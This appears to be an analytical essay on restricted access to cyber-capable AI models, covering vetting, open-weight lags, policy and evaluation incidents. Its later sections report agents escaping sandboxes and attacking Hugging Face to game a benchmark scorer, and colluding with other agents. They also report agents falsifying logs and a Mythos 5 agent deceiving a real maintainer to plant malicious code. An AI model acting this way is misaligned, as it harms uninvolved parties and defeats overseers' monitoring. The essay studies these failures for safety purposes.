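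None of these measures stops an approved employee who decides to misuse the model. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers and limits the number of users, and both companies monitor what approved users do. In an invented example where one approved user in 10,000 turns dishonest each year, an organisation with 75 users would have less than a 1% chance of a case in a year, but 1,000 such organisations would together have seven or eight cases a year. Even a very low rate of dishonesty therefore becomes a problem as the programme grows, and OpenAI's Daybreak already includes thousands of security professionals.

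Dishonest insiders are also hard to detect, because offensive work is their job. A penetration tester may send nearly identical requests whether he wants an exploit for a client or for himself. To tell the difference, the developer would need to compare the targets the client approved with those the model attacked.

### Partners and stolen weights

Every organisation with access gives unauthorised users another possible way in. Those who used Mythos Preview got in through a contractor's environment, so the security of Anthropic's own systems may have made little difference. Anthropic now requires separate approval before a customer uses its less restricted models to serve clients. In an approved managed service, the customer's staff operate the model, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients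 write their own prompts.

OpenAI also forbids ordinary Daybreak customers from passing access on to others, but runs a separate programme for partners that do. In August, Axios reported that companies including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike could build OpenAI's models into security products and client services. This spreads the benefits without giving every client an account, but OpenAI then depends on each partner to control who can direct the model and what they see.

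The theft of a model's weights would be the most complete failure of restricted access. A thief could run the model on his own hardware, without an account, a filter or any monitoring by the developer, and could also train it to stop refusing requests. Vetting users does not prevent theft, so the developer has to rely on the security of the computers that store and run the model.

OpenAI has used GPT-6 Cyber to look for weaknesses in its own systems, including those it uses to train models. Help Net Security reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the computers underneath. OpenAI patched software and tightened network restrictions as a result. The tests also show that a model of this kind can break some of the barriers developers rely on to contain attackers.

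### What restriction costs small defenders

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage. Attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, while an independent researcher with Blue gets ordinary refusals from OpenAI's most capable models. Someone who tests systems alone can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access either.

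A small company can apply for Red Team Access but may find it hard to qualify. If it lacks an accreditation or a public record of finding flaws, it needs a business registration at least a year old and at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It also needs public information about its services and a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements are a sensible way to catch front companies, but they also exclude a skilled tester who started a business last month. A criminal could buy a company that is over a year old, so the certifications and references probably do more to keep attackers out than the registration.

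Large companies have had a considerable head start. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Project Glasswing and are also early users of GPT-6 Cyber. Both sell security products, so access to a model their competitors can't use could help their business and their customers. Axios calls the AI companies kingmakers because they now have some influence over who succeeds in cybersecurity.

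Approval delays can matter even to defenders who qualify. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. But Anthropic's target is two days, which would be too slow for a company already under attack, and Red Team Access has a target of two weeks, which heavy demand has lengthened. Alex Goller of Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says that responders to the Hugging Face breach couldn't use frontier models, and he thinks Daybreak Blue fixes this gap. However, it can help only organisations that apply before they need access, and many small ones will not think to do that.

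The developers have several replies. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. It also argues that organisations can benefit from these models through its cyber partners, without running a specialised programme of their own. Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for groups that help open-source maintainers secure their software, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

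Small defenders without access still benefit when someone else finds and fixes flaws in the software they use. Partners in Project Glasswing found over 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in about two months. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, according to TechCrunch, and reported 304 critical findings to maintainers with proposed patches. A clinic that runs Linux doesn't need access to GPT-6 Cyber to install those patches.

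This reply works for widely used software but not for the clinic's own website or a mistake in its network settings. A vetted partner could look for those problems, if the clinic can afford one. Patches also help only after someone installs them. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them, so a flaw that a restricted model finds quickly may remain exploitable for some time.

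Neither developer has published how many honest applicants it rejects or how long small organisations wait compared with large ones. Those figures would show how much of the burden falls on small defenders.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the US government a role in deciding who gets early access to some models. It applies to "covered frontier models", a category based on advanced cyber capabilities. The government was to develop a classified process for testing whether a model qualifies, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision, according to BGR Group (2026).

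The order set a deadline of 1 August for a voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that, under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and A&O Shearman attributes the shorter period to a compromise between national security officials and opponents of regulation. The developer and the government can then choose the trusted partners together to help protect critical infrastructure.

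For a programme like Project Glasswing, this could delay some defenders' access to a new model by up to a month. It could also make the choice of partners depend less on a company's commercial interests, though the government has interests of its own. For example, it might give a foreign hospital lower priority than an American power company, even if the same software flaw threatens both.

The order requires none of this and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), expressly rules out a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. It concerns early access, so developers still decide how to vet the much larger number of customers who apply later. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a separate instruction to prioritise criminal enforcement against AI-enabled attacks. This may be the order's main contribution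 to accountability, because knowing a user's identity deters misuse only if prosecution is likely.

An analysis on Mondaq argues that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because developers that stay out risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. The argument gained some support ten days after Trump signed the order, when the government's export controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone, including its vetted customers. Those controls were separate from the voluntary framework, but they showed developers that the government could restrict access to a model even when its maker wanted to keep selling it.

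## What can either control do once model weights are public?

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could shut it off for every user because the model ran only where Anthropic controlled access. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that ability, because it cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the developer gives up

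As with stolen weights, someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't go through the developer's accounts, access tiers or filters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, so developers can't apply them to every copy once the weights are public. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still screen its own customers, but a customer it bans can use the same model through another host.

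Training builds refusals into the weights, so a downloaded model still has them. But whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away, as the Safety Gap study did with Llama and Qwen models, and tamper-resistant safeguards have so far proved fairly brittle. One skilled person can also remove refusals for many others by sharing the altered model.

Some leading open models refuse little even before anyone removes their safety training. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally declined AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied after a few more tries. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI before its weights were due to be released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting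 exploits or offensive operations. At the time of the test, Moonshot could still have added filters. These results fit Scale AI's finding that the worst open-weight model it tested gave usable help on 44% of misuse prompts.

For a model like this, the main limit on misuse is how well it can attack.

### How far behind are the open models?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It matched each open model with a closed model that scored about the same, then counted the months between their releases.

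AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated intrusion that GPT-5.5 had completed in two of ten attempts. It covers about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model even at its release. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range suggests.

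Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so they are limited evidence about the hardest work. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because there are fewer of them and they have no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than they look. More importantly, the closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all predate April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

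The lag between closed and open-weight models depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April. Kimi K3 completed it in July, just over three months later, but in only one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, so the lag measured by that result was still growing.

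Newer measurements also disagree. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, scored as well on Epoch's cyber index as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch puts the average lag in general ability since January at about four months, which suggests that open models have been slower to catch up in cyber than in general ability. The difference between Epoch's and AISI's cyber estimates doesn't show that the gap widened again after July, because the two organisations use different tests.

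Some direct comparisons from November look much closer:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (July) | Kimi K3: 32% | Leading US models: 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench, attacker's code runs (July) | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Leading US models: 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average progress (July) | Kimi K3: step 17 of 32 | Leading US models: step 28.5 |
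| Two simulated company networks (November) | DeepSeek: 73% of goals | GPT-6 Sol: 81% |
| The harder of those two networks (November) | DeepSeek: 21 of 31 goals | GPT-6 Sol: 27 of 31 |
| Planted flaws in web applications (November) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |

The ExploitBench average for US models comes from The Decoder. The evaluation company Vals ran the two network tests, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports the results. Vals used the restricted Daybreak version of GPT-6 Sol, so ordinary safeguards shouldn't explain the small gap. But Sol is not OpenAI's strongest model, and the gap widened when the attack had to move from one company's network into another's.

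The Israeli company A Security ran the web test, which covered five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, each model worked inside A Security's own system of four agents and followed up the same 100 leads. This setup removes much of the long-range planning that open models seem to be weak at. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* also found GLM-5.3 competitive, but at detecting flaws rather than exploiting them.

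The gap is clearer on longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Even if it solved those three every time, its average success rate would be only 23%, compared with Irregular's averages of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, although Irregular may not have used exactly the same scenarios for those models.

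### Restricted access as a delay

If a developer withholds a new capability from the public and an open-weight model matches it L months later, the restriction delays attackers by at most L months. The delay is shorter if a competitor releases something similar sooner, or if someone steals the model or gains unauthorized access to it, as the Discord group did with Mythos Preview.

What those months are worth depends on how many flaws defenders fix before the capability spreads. As a simple model, suppose that defenders know about N serious flaws at the start, and that each month users install fixes for a share p of those that remain. The number still exploitable after L months is

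N · (1 − p)ᴸ

Partners in Project Glasswing had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June, so the table uses N = 10,000. The monthly rates are invented. The columns for 4 and 7 months use AISI's estimates.

| Fixed and installed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Left after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,100 | 7,000 | 4,900 |
| 15% | 5,200 | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 2,400 | 800 | 70 |

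If defenders fix only 5% of the remaining flaws each month, most are still open after a seven-month delay, and restriction achieves little. At 30% a month, defenders fix three-quarters of them in just four months. Extending the delay from four months to seven lets defenders fix about 2,000 more flaws at 15% a month, but only about 1,200 more at 5%. Speeding up patching can therefore help more than lengthening the delay. Defenders who fix 15% a month have fewer flaws left after four months than those who fix 5% have after seven, and almost as few as the slower defenders have after 14.

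The 14-month column comes from Anthropic's forecast. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, so the forecast implies a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months. Based on AISI's lags, the head start would end sooner, between early August and early November 2026.

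The two forecasts describe different events. Anthropic was predicting what many companies would have, including those that keep their weights private. GPT-5.5 had already come close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests by then. For restricted access, the date that matters most is when the first open-weight model catches up, because one such model is enough to end the delay.

It is debatable whether that has happened. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 is Mythos-class. If he is right, the delay was about four months to Z.ai's announcement on 14 August, and somewhat longer to the release of the weights. But Epoch's lag of 6 to 7 months puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Irregular's results also fit better with a model that is still some way behind Mythos.

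Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first released the model only to trusted partners. A short delay like this can let defenders scan important software before attackers have the model. Unlike Anthropic, though, Z.ai could not keep filters and bans in place for everyone once the model was public.

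### What defenders did with the time

Some evidence suggests that early access to Mythos Preview sped up the search for flaws. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper comparing 13 large firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws per firm each month than expected, an increase of about 120% on a base of 29. The increase fell to about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large firms outside China. This smaller estimate seems safer because those firms are more similar to the 13. Anthropic also chose the 13 firms, and they may have been about to improve anyway.

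However, users may not have patched these flaws, even though they have been disclosed. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because the change reveals what was wrong with the old version. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. Open models can now do some of this too. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), another Epoch AI study, found that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the updates. Each exploit cost about $1,000.

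The value of a delay depends on how quickly users install fixes. When a restricted model finds thousands of flaws, developers publish thousands of fixes, and each fix gives a clue to an attacker with a weaker open model. If most users install updates quickly, they benefit greatly, but a hospital that installs them a year late could be worse off than if nobody had found the flaws. The rate p in the formula therefore has to count installed fixes, and the risk from each unpatched flaw rises when its fix becomes public.

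### Is it futile to restrict closed models?

Critics of restricted access argue that attackers can already get what they need from open models, so the limits mostly affect honest customers. Nick Mo, chief executive of Ridge Security, takes this view in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, arguing that limiting access for legitimate customers only makes security harder.

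The breach at Hugging Face supports the point about defenders. Responders used GLM-5.2 to help fight off OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j says in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that the responders couldn't use frontier models, as does Alex Goller of Illumio. The restriction left a defender with a weaker model in an emergency. But the open model was still useful, so open release also reduces the harm that restricted access does to defenders.

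Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concludes that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Papadatos has the better argument for organisations that are slow to patch, but Delangue's seems more plausible for a company with a capable security team.

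Lambert goes further than most critics. In early autumn, over a month after Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos openly. He was answering warnings like the one from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had caused little visible change.

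By 30 October, Lambert was less sure of his argument. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures led some people to call the month "Black October". The disclosures don't settle whether he was right, since both attackers and defenders can find more flaws with AI, and defenders are usually the ones who disclose them.

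His argument has two weaknesses. GLM-5.3 may be less capable than Mythos Preview, in which case its release didn't test his claim. Glasswing partners also had months to find and fix flaws before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, so the calm he observed may be partly due to the delay he considers unnecessary.

The cost of running large models is now one of the weaker points that replies to the critics usually make. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Vals found a similar difference, with each run costing $2 to $3 for DeepSeek and $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, points out that low prices also help companies test their own systems.

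These prices are for hosted models, and a host may keep records or close an account. Running a model privately costs more. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of four 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, leaving no room for the model's working data. The expense might stop a teenager, but not a ransomware gang with a steady income.

The skill an attack requires is a better reply, though it applies unevenly. An attacker doesn't need to know how to remove refusals if someone else shares an altered model, but they still have to choose a target, get past its defenders and make money from the result. The abilities that developers withhold may not be what limits many criminals. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in zero-day use by September and notes that opportunistic attackers do well enough with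 flaws that are years old. This makes open models less alarming, but it also means that restricting a model that finds zero-days won't do much about ordinary crime.

The strongest reply is the gap in absolute ability. A lag of a few months can hide a large difference when progress is fast. Suppose the difficulty of the attacks a model can complete doubles every d months. The frontier is then ahead by a factor of

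2^(L/d)

With a six-month lag, the factor is 2 if difficulty doubles every six months and 4 if it doubles every three months. So the gap in ability can grow even if the lag stays the same.

GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy test, a simulated company network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve, which shows how much one generation can matter. The network had no deliberately planted attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). With safeguards off, the median cost of a successful run was $429 for Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At those prices, the main obstacles for an attacker who wants this ability are refusals, filters and access limits.

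If the 4 to 7 month lag reported by AISI held, an open model would match Astra between January and April 2027. Until then, restrictions on Astra's offensive abilities protect organisations with good defences. They do less for a small, badly defended company, because an attacker doesn't need Astra to break into it. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker would have a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts, assuming no one noticed the earlier ones.

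### What attackers are known to use

Vendors describe attackers' use of altered open models more confidently than the public evidence supports. Mo says that criminals already use models with their refusals removed and that such models are widely available. He may well be right, but he gives no example, and his company sells security testing.

The attack on Taiwan's government in 2026 is better documented. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that the attackers used open-source AI agents to automate it. This is good evidence that attackers use freely available AI tools. The description alone doesn't establish that the attackers ran an open-weight model, or that anyone had altered it, because open-source agent software can also direct a closed model through an ordinary account.

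Reports of other recent cases are even less specific. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, without naming any models. Google doesn't believe that the criminals behind the first zero-day exploit it attributed to AI used Gemini, but that doesn't mean they used an open model.

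A lack of evidence of misuse is less reassuring for models with public weights than for closed models. Anthropic can describe what attackers asked Claude to do because it has their requests. Nobody has such records for a model on a criminal's own server, so investigators have to rely on traces left in victims' systems, seized computers or the attackers' own mistakes. Even widespread misuse could therefore produce only a few confirmed cases.

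## Do these controls stop a model that attacks without being asked?

Refusals, filters, bans and vetting mostly deal with people who want to misuse a model. But a model can also attack someone while doing a legitimate job. Suppose a hospital hires a vetted security firm to test its patient website. If the firm's model can't get into the website, it might break into the company that hosts the hospital's email to look for a password, even though the firm didn't ask it to and the email company never agreed to be tested.

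In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI treats malicious users and a model's own unauthorised actions as separate dangers that need separate safeguards. A model has to judge a request to refuse a harmful user, but to use only the systems and take only the actions it has permission for, it has to judge each of its own steps, sometimes days into a task. Vetting addresses only the danger from users, so switching it off doesn't change how often the model exceeds its permission when the customer is honest.

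### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran the ExploitGym benchmark on several of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

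OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Sol's cyber classifiers were off. But neither model was a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with any request, so Sol presumably still had its ordinary refusal training.

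The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to message each other, and about 700 joined the attack. Most already had an answer OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly expected the scorer to also check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

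But the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

Wijk and colleagues found from the agents' written reasoning that they often knew they were out of scope, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active during the main attack joined in. A few declined. One agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then continued because it treated another agent's go-ahead as authorisation. So even a model that tries to respect permission can join an unauthorised attack if it doesn't know who is entitled to give permission.

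OpenAI thinks training contributed to this behaviour. During one of the training runs that produced the internal model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training reinforced the behaviour. The reward formula for refusal training shows how this can happen. If a cheat and an honest solution earn the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that also assess how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is impossible.

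### Would the production safeguards have prevented it?

In September, OpenAI wrote that it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. It had published three supporting results in August:

- On a test OpenAI built after the breach, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions.
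- An automated system that reviews agents' actions flagged many of the dangerous ones when OpenAI ran it on records of the incident.
- OpenAI's current monitor of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These results make the claim plausible, but they don't prove it. If a 100-fold reduction had applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. They might well have failed, because the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing their work. But one agent found the credentials that gave the others access, so a small number could still have been dangerous.

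The third result concerns the monitor OpenAI had in late August, not the one it had in July. During the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitoring better at catching this sort of behaviour. If the tested monitor included those improvements, catching the same incident was an easy test.

An alert also prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the May activity was. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

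The independent investigation doesn't settle the question. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the effectiveness of safeguards, and the investigators did not have access to the internal model or see OpenAI's report before publication. They did find that agents had falsified some of the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These falsifications were small experiments, and the preparations for them remained visible, but falsification on a larger scale would make a monitor that relies on such records less reliable.

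### AISI's 122 runs

Later in July, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The split between models follows from AISI's published totals:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
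|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

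AISI's setup was partly responsible. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI acknowledges in its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. A human tester, though, wouldn't normally need to be told not to deceive an uninvolved volunteer. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but agents went out of scope even in some runs where they had everything they needed.

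Less serious violations are common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least sometimes. Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI counts as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to complete the task, so most of these attempts may have been much milder than attacking a stranger.

A separate incident at Irregular shows how a model can attack a real target by mistake. OpenAI reports that its models were told they had no internet access, but an error in the test environment gave it to them. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise. A working network barrier would have helped, but better alignment might not have, because the model had been wrongly told it was offline.

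### Astra's conflicting results

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a honeypot test, which puts tempting but forbidden targets near a model's assigned task. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether the model would try to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure. Without production safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

AISI's simulations were much less reassuring. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that AISI gave Astra difficult challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed incidentally available. Other AI models simulated the response to every action, so no real system was at risk. According to Transformer, Astra wrote malicious code for an out-of-scope open-source project and created fake identities to deceive its developers,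 much as Mythos 5 had done to real people. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's previous models did.

The published rates for Astra differ. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rate of up to 12% when it was unclear whether internet use was in scope. The Next Web reports 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for Sol, both with OpenAI's cyber filters off. The two Astra figures may come from different conditions or rounds of testing, so neither should be treated as the model's general rate.

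Astra may have learned to avoid the situations that caused the Hugging Face breach without learning to respect limits in general, which could explain the conflict with OpenAI's honeypot. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the breach, takes roughly this view. As quoted by Transformer, he thinks a drop from a high rate to almost zero suggests OpenAI fixed specific problems and left the underlying drives in place.

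Another possibility is that Astra respects stated limits but takes risks when the limits are unclear. OpenAI reports that Astra is much better than Sol at obeying explicit restrictions, and in OpenAI's tests Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had denied it permission. If this is right, a customer can reduce the risk by defining the scope precisely. But the customer would have to anticipate what the model might try, which AISI failed to do in July.

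OpenAI's evidence from ordinary work is also mixed. In its simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Less serious flags were almost equally common for both models, according to the LessWrong post, and Socket reports that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

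### The honeypot scores of the specialised models

OpenAI also reports honeypot results for the models it gives to vetted customers. Without the safety prompt it adds in deployment, GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed in scope in 94.49% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93%. GPT-5.6-Cyber left scope about once in 18 runs, and GPT-6 Cyber about once in 1,400. These figures shouldn't be compared with Sol's 56%, because the tests may have differed in difficulty.

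If each run counts equally, GPT-6 Cyber's score of 99.93% with at least one failure requires more than 1,300 runs, so it can't be due to luck in a small test. One failure in 1,400 runs would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%.

The model may also have recognised some of the runs as tests. Suppose it recognises a share t of the runs and always behaves well in those, but leaves scope at rate q when it thinks the situation is real. The measured rate is then

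(1 − t) × q

If GPT-6 Cyber recognised 90% of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, for example, its rate in the runs it thought were real would be 0.7%, ten times the measured 0.07%. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests on Astra, the model it used to make GPT-6 Cyber.

A model that believes it is in a test could also behave worse, and if it is wrong, it could harm real people even if it would never knowingly do so. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent in AISI's July incident appears to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise. AISI calls its evidence mixed, and Schneier on Security notes that, according to AISI's technical report, the models at one point seemed to recognise that they were dealing with the "real GitHub", the site that hosts the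 project's code.

OpenAI's honeypot scores come from its own tests of its models, and no outside team appears to have replicated them. AISI's simulations are the closest independent check, and they gave a worse result for Astra. For a good replication, OpenAI would give outsiders access to GPT-6 Cyber and let them write scenarios it hasn't seen. Otherwise, the model may have been trained on situations much like those in the test.

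### Why vetted users depend more on the model's restraint

Vetted customers, such as those with Daybreak Red access, often get a model that refuses less. The refusals and filters that developers relax for them might also have stopped an unauthorised attack. A model that refuses to attack any live website won't attack the wrong one, but once a model will attack a client's systems, safety depends much more on whether it correctly identifies where those systems end and stops there.

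Even perfect vetting can't remove this risk, but a better-aligned model would reduce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 honest firms each run 10,000 jobs a year, and that one job in 1,000 presents a temptation like those in the honeypot test. The firms' models would leave scope about 550 times a year at GPT-5.6-Cyber's measured rate, and about seven times at GPT-6 Cyber's.

Technical limits can help too. A customer can let an agent connect only to the client's systems and require a person to approve anything beyond them. AISI concluded from its own incident that good containment shouldn't depend on a model not testing its boundaries. But the agents in the Hugging Face breach got out of an environment that OpenAI had tested and validated, so a customer with fewer resources can't rely on containment alone.

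For Astra, OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In security work, authorised and unauthorised attacks can involve the same actions, so a monitor needs an accurate record of what the client has permitted to tell them apart.

Vetting can help indirectly if it selects customers who can supervise the model and contain its mistakes. For example, Anthropic requires red teams to restrict their outbound connections, which can limit how far a model gets after it leaves scope. But the model's alignment still largely determines how often it leaves scope.
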